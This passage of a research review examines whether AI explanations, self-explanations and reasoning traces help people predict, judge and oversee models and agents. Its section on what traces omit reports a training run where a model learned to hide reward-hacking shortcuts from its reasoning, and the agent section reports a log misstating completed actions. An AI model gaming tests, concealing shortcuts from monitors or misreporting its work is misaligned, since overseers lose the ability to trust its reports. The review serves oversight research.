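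### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes that AI systems should often give people evidence for and against their options instead of a recommendation. In his framework, evaluative AI, the system can rule out unlikely options, and the person chooses which options to examine. A doctor who suspects influenza could ask what supports and contradicts that diagnosis, then do the same for pneumonia. The aim is for people to test their own ideas against the evidence.

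Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled test. They asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. The AI calculated the weight of evidence that each feature x gave for a price range h:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)]

For example, if 60% of expensive houses but 20% of the others are in a certain area, being in that area adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the evidence for a high price. A negative number is evidence against a high price.

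One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price range it referred to. The third group, which used evaluative AI, saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence with prediction hidden | Evidence for every option |
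|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Hiding the prediction seems to explain the whole reduction in over-reliance, because the second and third groups agreed with wrong predictions about equally often. Without the evidence on the other options, people had trouble interpreting what they saw and disagreed with many correct predictions.

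Evaluative AI still led people to disagree with more correct predictions than an open recommendation did. If rejecting a correct prediction is as bad as accepting a wrong one, these figures favour evaluative AI only when the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time. In the experiment it was wrong 50% of the time, which favoured evaluative AI. Some of the agreement may also have been coincidental, because two of the groups never saw a prediction and the experiment had no group without AI for comparison.

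The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The third group scored significantly better than the others. But someone 50% confident in every answer would score 0.25 whatever they chose, so even the best group was overconfident. Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a recommendation. For one expensive house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

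*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to use 20 characteristics to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. In the evaluative AI group, people had to click to see the evidence for and against.

| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
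| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 |

After a correction for multiple tests, the Brier scores did not differ significantly (p = .154). Without the correction, the published averages and spreads imply that evaluative AI scored about 0.02 to 0.09 worse than a bare recommendation, but this is the widest gap in the table, and picking it out exaggerates the difference. Workload ratings were similar in all five groups.

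The poor result may be partly because people did not always look at the evidence. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened it in every round, whereas, according to Kornowicz, Le and colleagues had displayed some evidence by default. His AI was also only slightly more accurate than people working alone, which left less room for any form of help to improve their estimates. When he asked people how they had decided, those in all four AI groups mentioned fewer of the individuals' characteristics than people without AI, so removing the recommendation did not restore their attention to these facts.

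### Separating a guess from a reason

Few of these experiments isolate the step that the learning theory describes, which is committing to a guess. The clearest test is the forcing condition in which people chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion. They received the same information as people who saw the suggestion immediately. But the main results combine this condition with two others, in which people clicked to see the suggestion or waited for it. The three did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that guessing works better than a delay. The 65-person comparison of guided review could not test the effect of guessing because everyone predicted first.

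The study of AI plans comes closest to testing questions about reasons. All four groups had already committed to a rating, so differences between them should come from the prompts, including any hints in the multiple-choice answers. Le and colleagues also had 95 other people write down why they chose each house price. They kept this experiment separate because they expected that explaining a choice would make people think harder and might change their decisions. They analysed the written reasons to see how people used the evidence. Randomly assigning people to write reasons or not would have let them test directly whether explaining to oneself improves decisions.

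Kornowicz describes an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people who saw explanations without recommendations made better decisions and learned more. The main experiments on ingredients, house prices and incomes measured only how well people decided while they had the AI's help. To measure learning, they would also have needed to test people later.

Most of this evidence concerns single recommendations, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that take a sequence of actions. Having a person wait 30 seconds before seeing advice is practical for a meal, but not for each of an agent's thousands of actions. An agent's mistake may also become apparent only many steps later, when the person has to work out which decision to question. The study of AI plans involved several steps, but participants reviewed a fixed plan and a finished draft rather than following an agent as its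 situation changed.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. For an agent, that would mean pausing at a few risky decisions. The agent's own uncertainty could help identify them, but this would miss decisions where the agent is confident but wrong.

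## Whether language models' explanations help people predict them

A language model can generate explanations of its own behaviour on request, so nobody has to design a chart or a search tree for each decision. Researchers have adapted the prediction task from the experiments with game-playing agents to test whether these explanations are useful. They measure simulatability, which is how well someone who has an explanation can predict a model's outputs.

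### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, a person reads a question and the model's explanation, then predicts the model's answer. But the explanation usually reveals the answer. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the question, the answer and the explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question. The usual score, simulatability gain, is the share of correct predictions with the explanation minus the share without it.

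*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an explanation that leads readers to a wrong prediction. A prompt asked the model Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, and the model picked it in 30 of 30 attempts. Its reasoning trace gave the show's fame as the reason. A reader who believed the trace would predict that the model would still pick the show if it were moved to the bottom of the list. After that move, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts, so position mattered more than fame. If the model had kept choosing the show, the trace would have passed this test, though another change to the prompt might still have shown it to be misleading.

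The repeated attempts matter because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about an explanation. A wrong prediction can also have a cause outside the explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe an example from Chen and others, who formalised the test for language models in 2024. A model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. The follow-up question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader who fully understands the explanation can still predict the wrong answer, because the answer depends on what the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

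### How well people predicted GPT-4

Hong and Roth (January 2026) ran the test with people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They collected answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 with two kinds of explanation, step-by-step reasoning written before the answer and a justification written after it.

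They changed the questions in seven ways. In three, a language model wrote a related question. The other four followed procedures based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which concern how much people say and how truthful, relevant and clear they are.

For the part with human participants, 28 volunteers predicted the answers of GPT-4, which the instructions called a "robot". The researchers told them to predict the robot's answer and not to give their own. Participants made each prediction first without the explanation and then with it. Each percentage for a single type of change comes from 100 questions:

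| How the question changed | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a new one | | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a new one | | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a new one | | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption changed | The king of France becomes a president | 36% | 40% |
| A key term changed | A car becomes a sports car | 76% | 80% |
| A quantity changed | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
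| Extra facts added | The pet in question is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| All questions | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two percentage points is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth give no significance test for these figures. A gain of that size would be significant only if people had switched between right and wrong on about 50 questions or fewer, even assuming that each person's answers are independent of each other. Some of the improvement could also come from seeing each question a second time, as in the rescue study. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people is therefore too strong.

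Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, much more than accuracy did. People with explanations felt nearly certain but still got more than a third of the questions wrong, so the explanations may have done some harm.

Participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. After reading that a national programme provides free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, one person worked out how the model would answer a question about guaranteed school lunches. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded from it that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, the explanation gave people no basis for a prediction. This may be why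 they did worse than chance on questions with a changed assumption.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so most researchers use a second language model to make the predictions. Hong and Roth did this on a larger scale, with a weaker and a stronger model as predictors. With explanations, the weaker model's accuracy rose by an average of about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15.

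These gains are many times larger than the human one, but they may not measure the same thing. People had to guess on every question, whereas the judges first assessed whether an answer could be inferred, and the study reports separately how often they guessed. Before seeing explanations, the weaker judge scored 40.5% on the questions with extra facts, below chance for yes/no questions and far below people's 76%. This is probably because questions it left unanswered counted as wrong. If so, part of its gain came from guessing more often.

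On the questions that people also answered, the judge gave the same prediction as the human participant 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. This is low agreement for questions with two possible answers, since two predictors who were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree on 58% of them. So if a language model predicts well with an explanation, that is weak evidence that a person would too.

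Other comparisons have been more favourable. According to Rachum and colleagues, De Bona and others (2024) found that language models could reproduce people's conclusions in tests of explanations, but Gao and others (2025) cautioned that the models do not always reproduce the variation in human behaviour. So a language model used in place of people might rank two explanations as people would, but not show how much either one helps a person.

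### Reasons compared with highlighted evidence

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared a model's own reasons with feature attributions, the text equivalent of saliency maps. Hong and Roth put the attributions into words with a template, for example "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentences.

Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The follow-up was another question about the same passage, and some questions had no answer in the text. GPT-5 mini predicted the answers to 1,204 follow-ups, with no human participants. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

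| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Rewording the influential text fluently removed most of its benefit, which is a reason not to judge an explanation by how well it reads. But exact matching also rewards a judge for copying a model's phrasing, which verbatim text or a sample of the model's reasoning could make easier.

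The large gain from step-by-step reasoning may also come from reasoning that reveals the model's answer. In Hong and Roth's example of a successful prediction, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes the statement that the passage does not mention such an office. The judge only had to read that statement to know that the model would decline to answer, as in the earlier experiments where an explanation of an agent's move contained its next move.

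The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is also specific to this study. In the January study, justifications written after the answer helped the judges slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did. Mayne and colleagues found that, in the Qwen 3 family, explanations written for users helped more than reasoning traces, which were about five times as long. The best kind of explanation seems to depend on the task and the model.

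### A large gain on structured cases

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most questions described a person by a few features and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. Each follow-up question described a similar case from the same dataset, usually with one or two features changed. Five other language models predicted how the tested models would answer 7,000 follow-ups.

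To allow for ceiling effects, the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, removing 34.7% of the errors. This share, the normalised gain, ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models.

Some explanations misled all the predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. That principle implies that the car should also continue if the men and women swap places, but GPT-5.2 then chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The normalised gain was 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes cases.

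Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong when they have it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The predictors may have been wrong without the explanation too, so the figure includes hard cases in which it merely failed to help. Randomness in the models' answers explains some of the predictors' errors, but not most. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% for predictors given the model's explanations.

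### No gain on unexpected behaviour

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues got a different result with open-ended prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. They used one language model to spot unexpected behaviour in another and to test possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, one model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts for a function whose inputs were called "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

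Five language models of varying strength then judged whether a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. An edit counted as changing it if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. The five models made these judgements from the conversation alone and with the explanation from the model being predicted added. The explanations did not help for either Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

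The researchers also trained both models to explain their behaviour, using the results of earlier investigations. The new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, so they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Whether they would help or mislead a person is unknown, which is another limit on using language models as stand-ins for people.

The two studies differ in what has to be explained. When a patient is described by a few features, the obvious explanation is which features counted and in which direction, whereas a long conversation may contain many possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues also chose behaviour that was surprising. An explanation that makes a model's behaviour sound sensible will help people predict ordinary cases but not surprising ones.

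### How a stand-in can bypass the explanation

A predictor can do well on many questions by working out the sensible answer, since a capable model will usually give it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tried to prevent this by telling their predictor that the model makes mistakes and that assuming a correct answer "will NOT work".

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) showed how far such a shortcut can go. A language model saw examples of a text classifier's decisions with explanations, then predicted the classifier's decisions on new texts. The explanations were of classifiers that sort texts into categories such as professions or emotions, so the results apply only indirectly to language models' explanations of their own behaviour.

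The researchers also tested the predictor with only a description of the task and the names of the categories, without examples or explanations. It still scored above 70% on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a predictor that always chose the correct category would score only 50%. To reach 70%, the predictor must also match at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably the same texts are difficult for both models.

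Adding explanations changed few predictions. One method described the category "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both averaged 71.2% on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explicitly telling the predictor to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the predictor has to learn what they mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation designed to name only the category behind each label, with no information about how the classifier decides. It beat all the real explanation methods.

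The measured gain from an explanation is too small when the predictor can solve the task alone, because even a good explanation can then add little, and too large when the explanation leaks the answer. In the study, the gains were clearest on emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, which fits the idea that predictors use explanations more when they cannot rely on what they already know. But it used fairly small language models without step-by-step reasoning, and one of its four predictors did not show the same pattern as the rest. Its results could also mean that the explanations contained little useful information.

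An older result also cannot show by itself whether the explanations were poor or the predictor failed to use them. ALMANACS, a benchmark that Mills and others published in 2023, used a language model as the predictor. According to Rachum and colleagues' summary, the predictor did no better with any explanation method than with no explanation. This result was a fair reason for pessimism at the time, but it concerned the models and methods of 2023, and the gains on structured cases show that it does not hold generally.

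### What a gain in prediction means

An explanation may improve people's predictions of a model's answers because it reveals how the model decides, or because it helps them find the answer any competent model would give. It can do the second without accurately describing how the model decides, for example by reminding the reader of a relevant fact or working through the problem.

One control is to swap in an explanation from a different model that gave the same original answer. Mayne and colleagues did this with models from five families:

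| Family of the model being predicted | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation improved predictions significantly more than another model's explanation did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But another model's explanation still provided 88% to 95% of the gain from the model's own. In the June study by Hong and Roth, Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters as much.

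If two models weigh a patient's symptoms in the same way, an accurate explanation of one also describes the other. The swap therefore measures only the part of the gain that comes from information particular to one model. It doesn't show whether the other nine-tenths comes from accurate descriptions of how the models decide or from general good sense.

Some of the shared part probably has a simpler source. When a model kept its original answer, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% for those with one. An argument for the original answer may have persuaded predictors that the model would keep it, and any model that gave the same answer could have produced such an argument.

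The most informative cases are those in which two models give the same answer at first but different answers to a follow-up question. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. The follow-up described the same employee with more education and a longer time at the company. GPT-5.2's explanation suggests that its answer should change, while Claude's suggests that it should not. The models did give different answers, and all five predictors got each model's answer right when given that model's explanation and wrong when given the other's. Common sense cannot account for this, since it would lead to the same prediction for both models. A test made up entirely of such cases would be a much more sensitive measure of whether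 explanations help than an average over all questions.

To improve the test further, Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the model's errors, because a reader who merely solves the problem will mispredict the model's answer in those cases. They also recommend using tasks that the predictor cannot easily solve unaided, and including an explanation that only leaks the answer as a comparison. The January study shows why errors need careful handling. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong, explanations made the judges much less likely to predict that it would give the same answer again, by up to 30 percentage points in some conditions. Hong and Roth present this as a helpful correction, but it improves prediction only if GPT-4 also changed its answer. The judges might instead have been moving towards the correct answer.

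The swap experiments used only language models as predictors, so they do not show whether people can detect the small part of an explanation that is specific to a model. A direct test would randomly assign people to read the model's own explanation, another model's explanation for the same answer, or no explanation. They would then predict the model's answers to follow-up questions on which the two models disagree.

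### From single answers to agents

Like most of the experiments on prompts to think first, these studies concern single answers. The study by Karvonen and colleagues comes closest to testing agents, because about 9% of the prompts in its main set came from agent transcripts. Even there, the predictor judged how an edit would affect one response.

Small errors add up over a sequence of steps. If explanations raise a person's accuracy from 72.5% to 82% per step, as they did for the language models that predicted GPT-5.2, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of predicting ten steps in a row correctly rises from 4% to 14%. That is a large relative improvement but still a poor basis for leaving an agent unattended. In practice the steps are not independent, and a person often needs to know only the outcome or whether the agent will do something harmful along the way.

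An explanation is also likely to become less useful as the agent's situation changes. Mayne and colleagues found that the normalised gain for Qwen3-32B fell steadily as they let follow-up cases differ from the original in up to one, then three, then five features. An agent that has edited files, read new pages and received error messages may be in a situation that differs from the one it explained much more than these cases differed from the original. Its explanation of the first step would then help only if it stated a rule the agent still follows.

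## Whether reasoning traces help people catch a model's mistakes

People usually read a language model's reasoning to decide whether to accept its answer, which is a different task from predicting how the model would answer another question. A reasoning trace could help by exposing a mistake, but it could also make every answer look well founded, leading people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

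### Accepting more answers or judging them better

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them wrongly, and a reader decides which answers to accept. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Correct judgements (of 100) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 25 | 55 | 45% |
| Persuasive explanation | 40 | 35 | 55 | 47% |
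| Informative explanation | 40 | 15 | 75 | 27% |

With either explanation, the reader accepts ten more right answers. The reader also accepts ten more wrong answers with the persuasive explanation, so the number of correct judgements stays at 55, but ten fewer with the informative one. The last column shows false trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

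These results depend on how often the model is right. If 90 of the 100 answers were right and the reader's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, the persuasive explanation would raise correct judgements from 59 to 75. Persuasion can therefore look like help in an experiment with a very accurate model, which is why Palod and colleagues chose problems on which half of the model's answers were wrong.

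### The false-trust experiment

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 125 people to five groups of 25. Each person judged eight answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, an open model whose full reasoning trace is visible to users.

One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

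| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The paper's table only partly supports the claim in its abstract that traces and one-sided arguments increase acceptance of a model's answers "regardless of their correctness". People who read an argument for the answer accepted 14 percentage points more of the right answers and 4 points more of the wrong ones. People who read the full trace accepted 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. By the paper's measure, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

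The researchers conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But people who read summaries also did slightly better at both than people who saw only the answers.

The groups were too small to settle these questions, and the main text gives no significance tests. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so two groups would have to differ by roughly 14 points to be significantly different, even if each person's judgements were independent. The only changes about that large were the increases in accepting right answers with the full trace and with the one-sided argument. The largest change in accepting wrong answers was 7 points, for the two-sided arguments. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that any form of explanation made people better or worse at rejecting wrong answers.

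If two-sided arguments help, it may be by making people more careful. In the paper's example, R1 has correctly solved an integral. The case against its answer lists mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but doesn't show that R1 made any of them, so a similar list could accompany almost any answer. Sources may be more useful because a reader can check them. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others (2025) in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

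How much people already knew may also matter. Participants who said they might be able to solve a problem with more time judged 47.4% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 64.0% with two-sided arguments. Participants who said they knew the solution immediately did better with only the answer (80.0%) than with two-sided arguments (61.5%). But people rarely said they knew a solution, and the 61.5% could come from as few as 13 judgements, 8 of them correct.

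### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgement, people who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards, so they had no connection with how R1 reached its answers.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Unhelpful traces may have served as a weak warning, since the published percentages imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about 45% of those with helpful traces. People rated each trace only after deciding about the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful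 because they had already rejected the answer.

### Finding planted errors

A reader who cannot solve a problem may still be able to find a faulty step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with 50 people, recruited mainly through announcements in university classes. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in every format, then inserted a single error into some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

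For this part of the study, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some versions contained an error and others did not. Participants chose the step with the error, or said that there was none or that they could not tell. The table shows how often they picked the right step when there was an error, and how often they reported an error when there was none:

| Format | Errors located | False alarms | Preferred overall |
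|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3 people |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 11 |
| Most common of several solutions | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 13 |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 11 |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 7 |

Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures. Its advantage over a plan in locating errors is probably real, since the percentages are consistent with people locating 21 of 22 errors with step-by-step reasoning and 12 of 21 with a plan. Its advantage in avoiding false alarms is much less certain. Those rates are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 error-free solutions for step-by-step reasoning and 5 in 24 for the series of smaller problems, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

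Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred formats that were worse for checking, but the preference was slight. Thirteen people chose the plan and eleven chose step-by-step reasoning. A clearer mismatch between preference and performance is that people located only 57% of the errors in the format with the most votes.

The tests also differed somewhat between formats. For the factual problems, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller-problems and template formats, because those allowed clean edits. Participants saw the same problem six times, which may have made errors easier to find. Someone who has just read a correct version that says half of 48 is 24 will notice if the next version gives 26.

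These rates are far higher than in the experiment on guided review, where people found less than a quarter of the faults in a game agent's look-ahead tree. But the solutions here had only about four steps, and participants knew there was at most one error to find. Real traces are often much longer. In a study cited in *ReTrace*, a small reasoning model averaged more than 15,000 tokens (words or word fragments) on mathematics questions.

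### Making traces easier to read

Raw reasoning traces are hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate reasoning about questions such as which events happened at the same time. Each of four groups of 25 read one kind of reasoning: R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, explanations a language model wrote from the traces, or short traces a program built from the relevant facts.

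On five-point scales, people rated the raw traces about 3.4 on average for qualities such as being easy to follow and consistent with the facts. The summaries and explanations mostly scored between 4.2 and 4.6, and the program's traces scored highest. People found the raw traces more mentally demanding than the summaries (4.65 against 2.87). The paper labels its figures medians, but values such as 4.55 look more like averages.

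Bhambri and colleagues also trained smaller models on each kind of trace. Three of the four models answered most accurately after training on R1's raw traces, which people found the least readable. A trace that helps a model reach the right answer may therefore not be a good explanation.

The study did not test whether readable traces help people judge answers. In the false-trust experiment, people judged correctly slightly more often with raw traces than with summaries (60.4% against 56.2%), although the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a company that replaces raw traces with summaries may make its product more pleasant to use while removing some clues that an answer is wrong.

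Another option is to keep the whole trace but organise it. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to divide R1's traces into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. People could see an overview of the phases and open any one to read the original text. One design arranged the phases in blocks, and the other along a timeline.

Eighteen people each studied three traces, one as raw text and one in each design. The interactive diagrams mostly helped them understand the model's reasoning:

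| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of people's summaries of the strategy (median, out of 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of steps spent on checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Workload (median, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Correctly judged whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

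The second row exaggerates the benefit, because the diagrams showed the share of steps in each phase, so people only had to read it off. The improvement in people's summaries is stronger evidence, because two researchers scored them without knowing which display each person had used. But people with the timeline were the worst at finding where the model became confident.

The diagrams made no visible difference to how well people judged answers, whatever their effect on comprehension. Nearly everyone judged correctly with every display, a ceiling effect that Felder and colleagues attribute to easy questions. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total. People could work this out in their heads and ignore the trace.

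### Why understanding a trace is not enough

Suppose a model misreads the question about Natalia and takes "half as many" to mean "half as many again". It calculates 72 clips for May, adds the 48 from April and answers 120. The right answer is 48 + 24 = 72. A reader could accurately summarise the model's strategy by saying that it worked out May's sales, added the two months and checked the sum, but would notice the mistake only by going back to the question.

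Repeated checking in a trace does little to guard against mistakes here, because a model that checks only the addition will confirm 120 every time. Yet checking makes up a large part of many traces, including 65% of the steps in R1's trace for the real clips question. Some of Felder and colleagues' participants had more doubts after seeing the model hesitate and recheck, but most said they trusted the answer more once they understood the process.

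On harder problems, a reader may understand every step of a trace without being able to tell whether it is true. Most people in the false-trust experiment were in this position. A clear trace gives such readers more claims to consider but no independent way to check them.

An error in a reasoning trace does not necessarily make the final answer wrong. In Lim and colleagues' study, every final answer was correct, including those that followed a planted error, so a reader who rejected every answer with a faulty step would have been wrong each time. Palod and colleagues also cite evidence that whether a trace is correct is only loosely related to whether the answer is. People therefore need to judge whether an error affects the answer, which is harder than finding the error.

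### What a trace can leave out

A reader can check only what a trace contains, and the trace may omit what caused the model's behaviour. This matters most when a model takes a shortcut, meaning it scores well without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training had rewarded the model for leaving out words that revealed a shortcut, which is easier than giving up the shortcut.

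Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During the run, shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

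For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 went unmentioned in the traces. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there would be 126 by the end, of which about 46 went unmentioned. Someone who relied on the traces would see about 80 shortcuts instead of 89 and might conclude that the model had improved.

This analysis involved no human readers, but it shows a limit on what even a perfect reader could learn from a trace. Better summaries and diagrams cannot add information that the trace never contained, so a person has to inspect the solution itself to catch a shortcut the trace doesn't mention.

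### People reviewing agents that use a computer

When an agent uses software tools, its trace also records actions, such as the pages it opened and the files it changed, so people have more to check and more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of people checking an agent that operates a web browser.

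In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once, using a display that listed the agent's plan and actions alongside summaries and screenshots. They could correct the agent or take over the browser. Even so, some of the final results were wrong:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
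| Compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two. A record of actions can be as misleading as a written reason if the agent writes the record itself.

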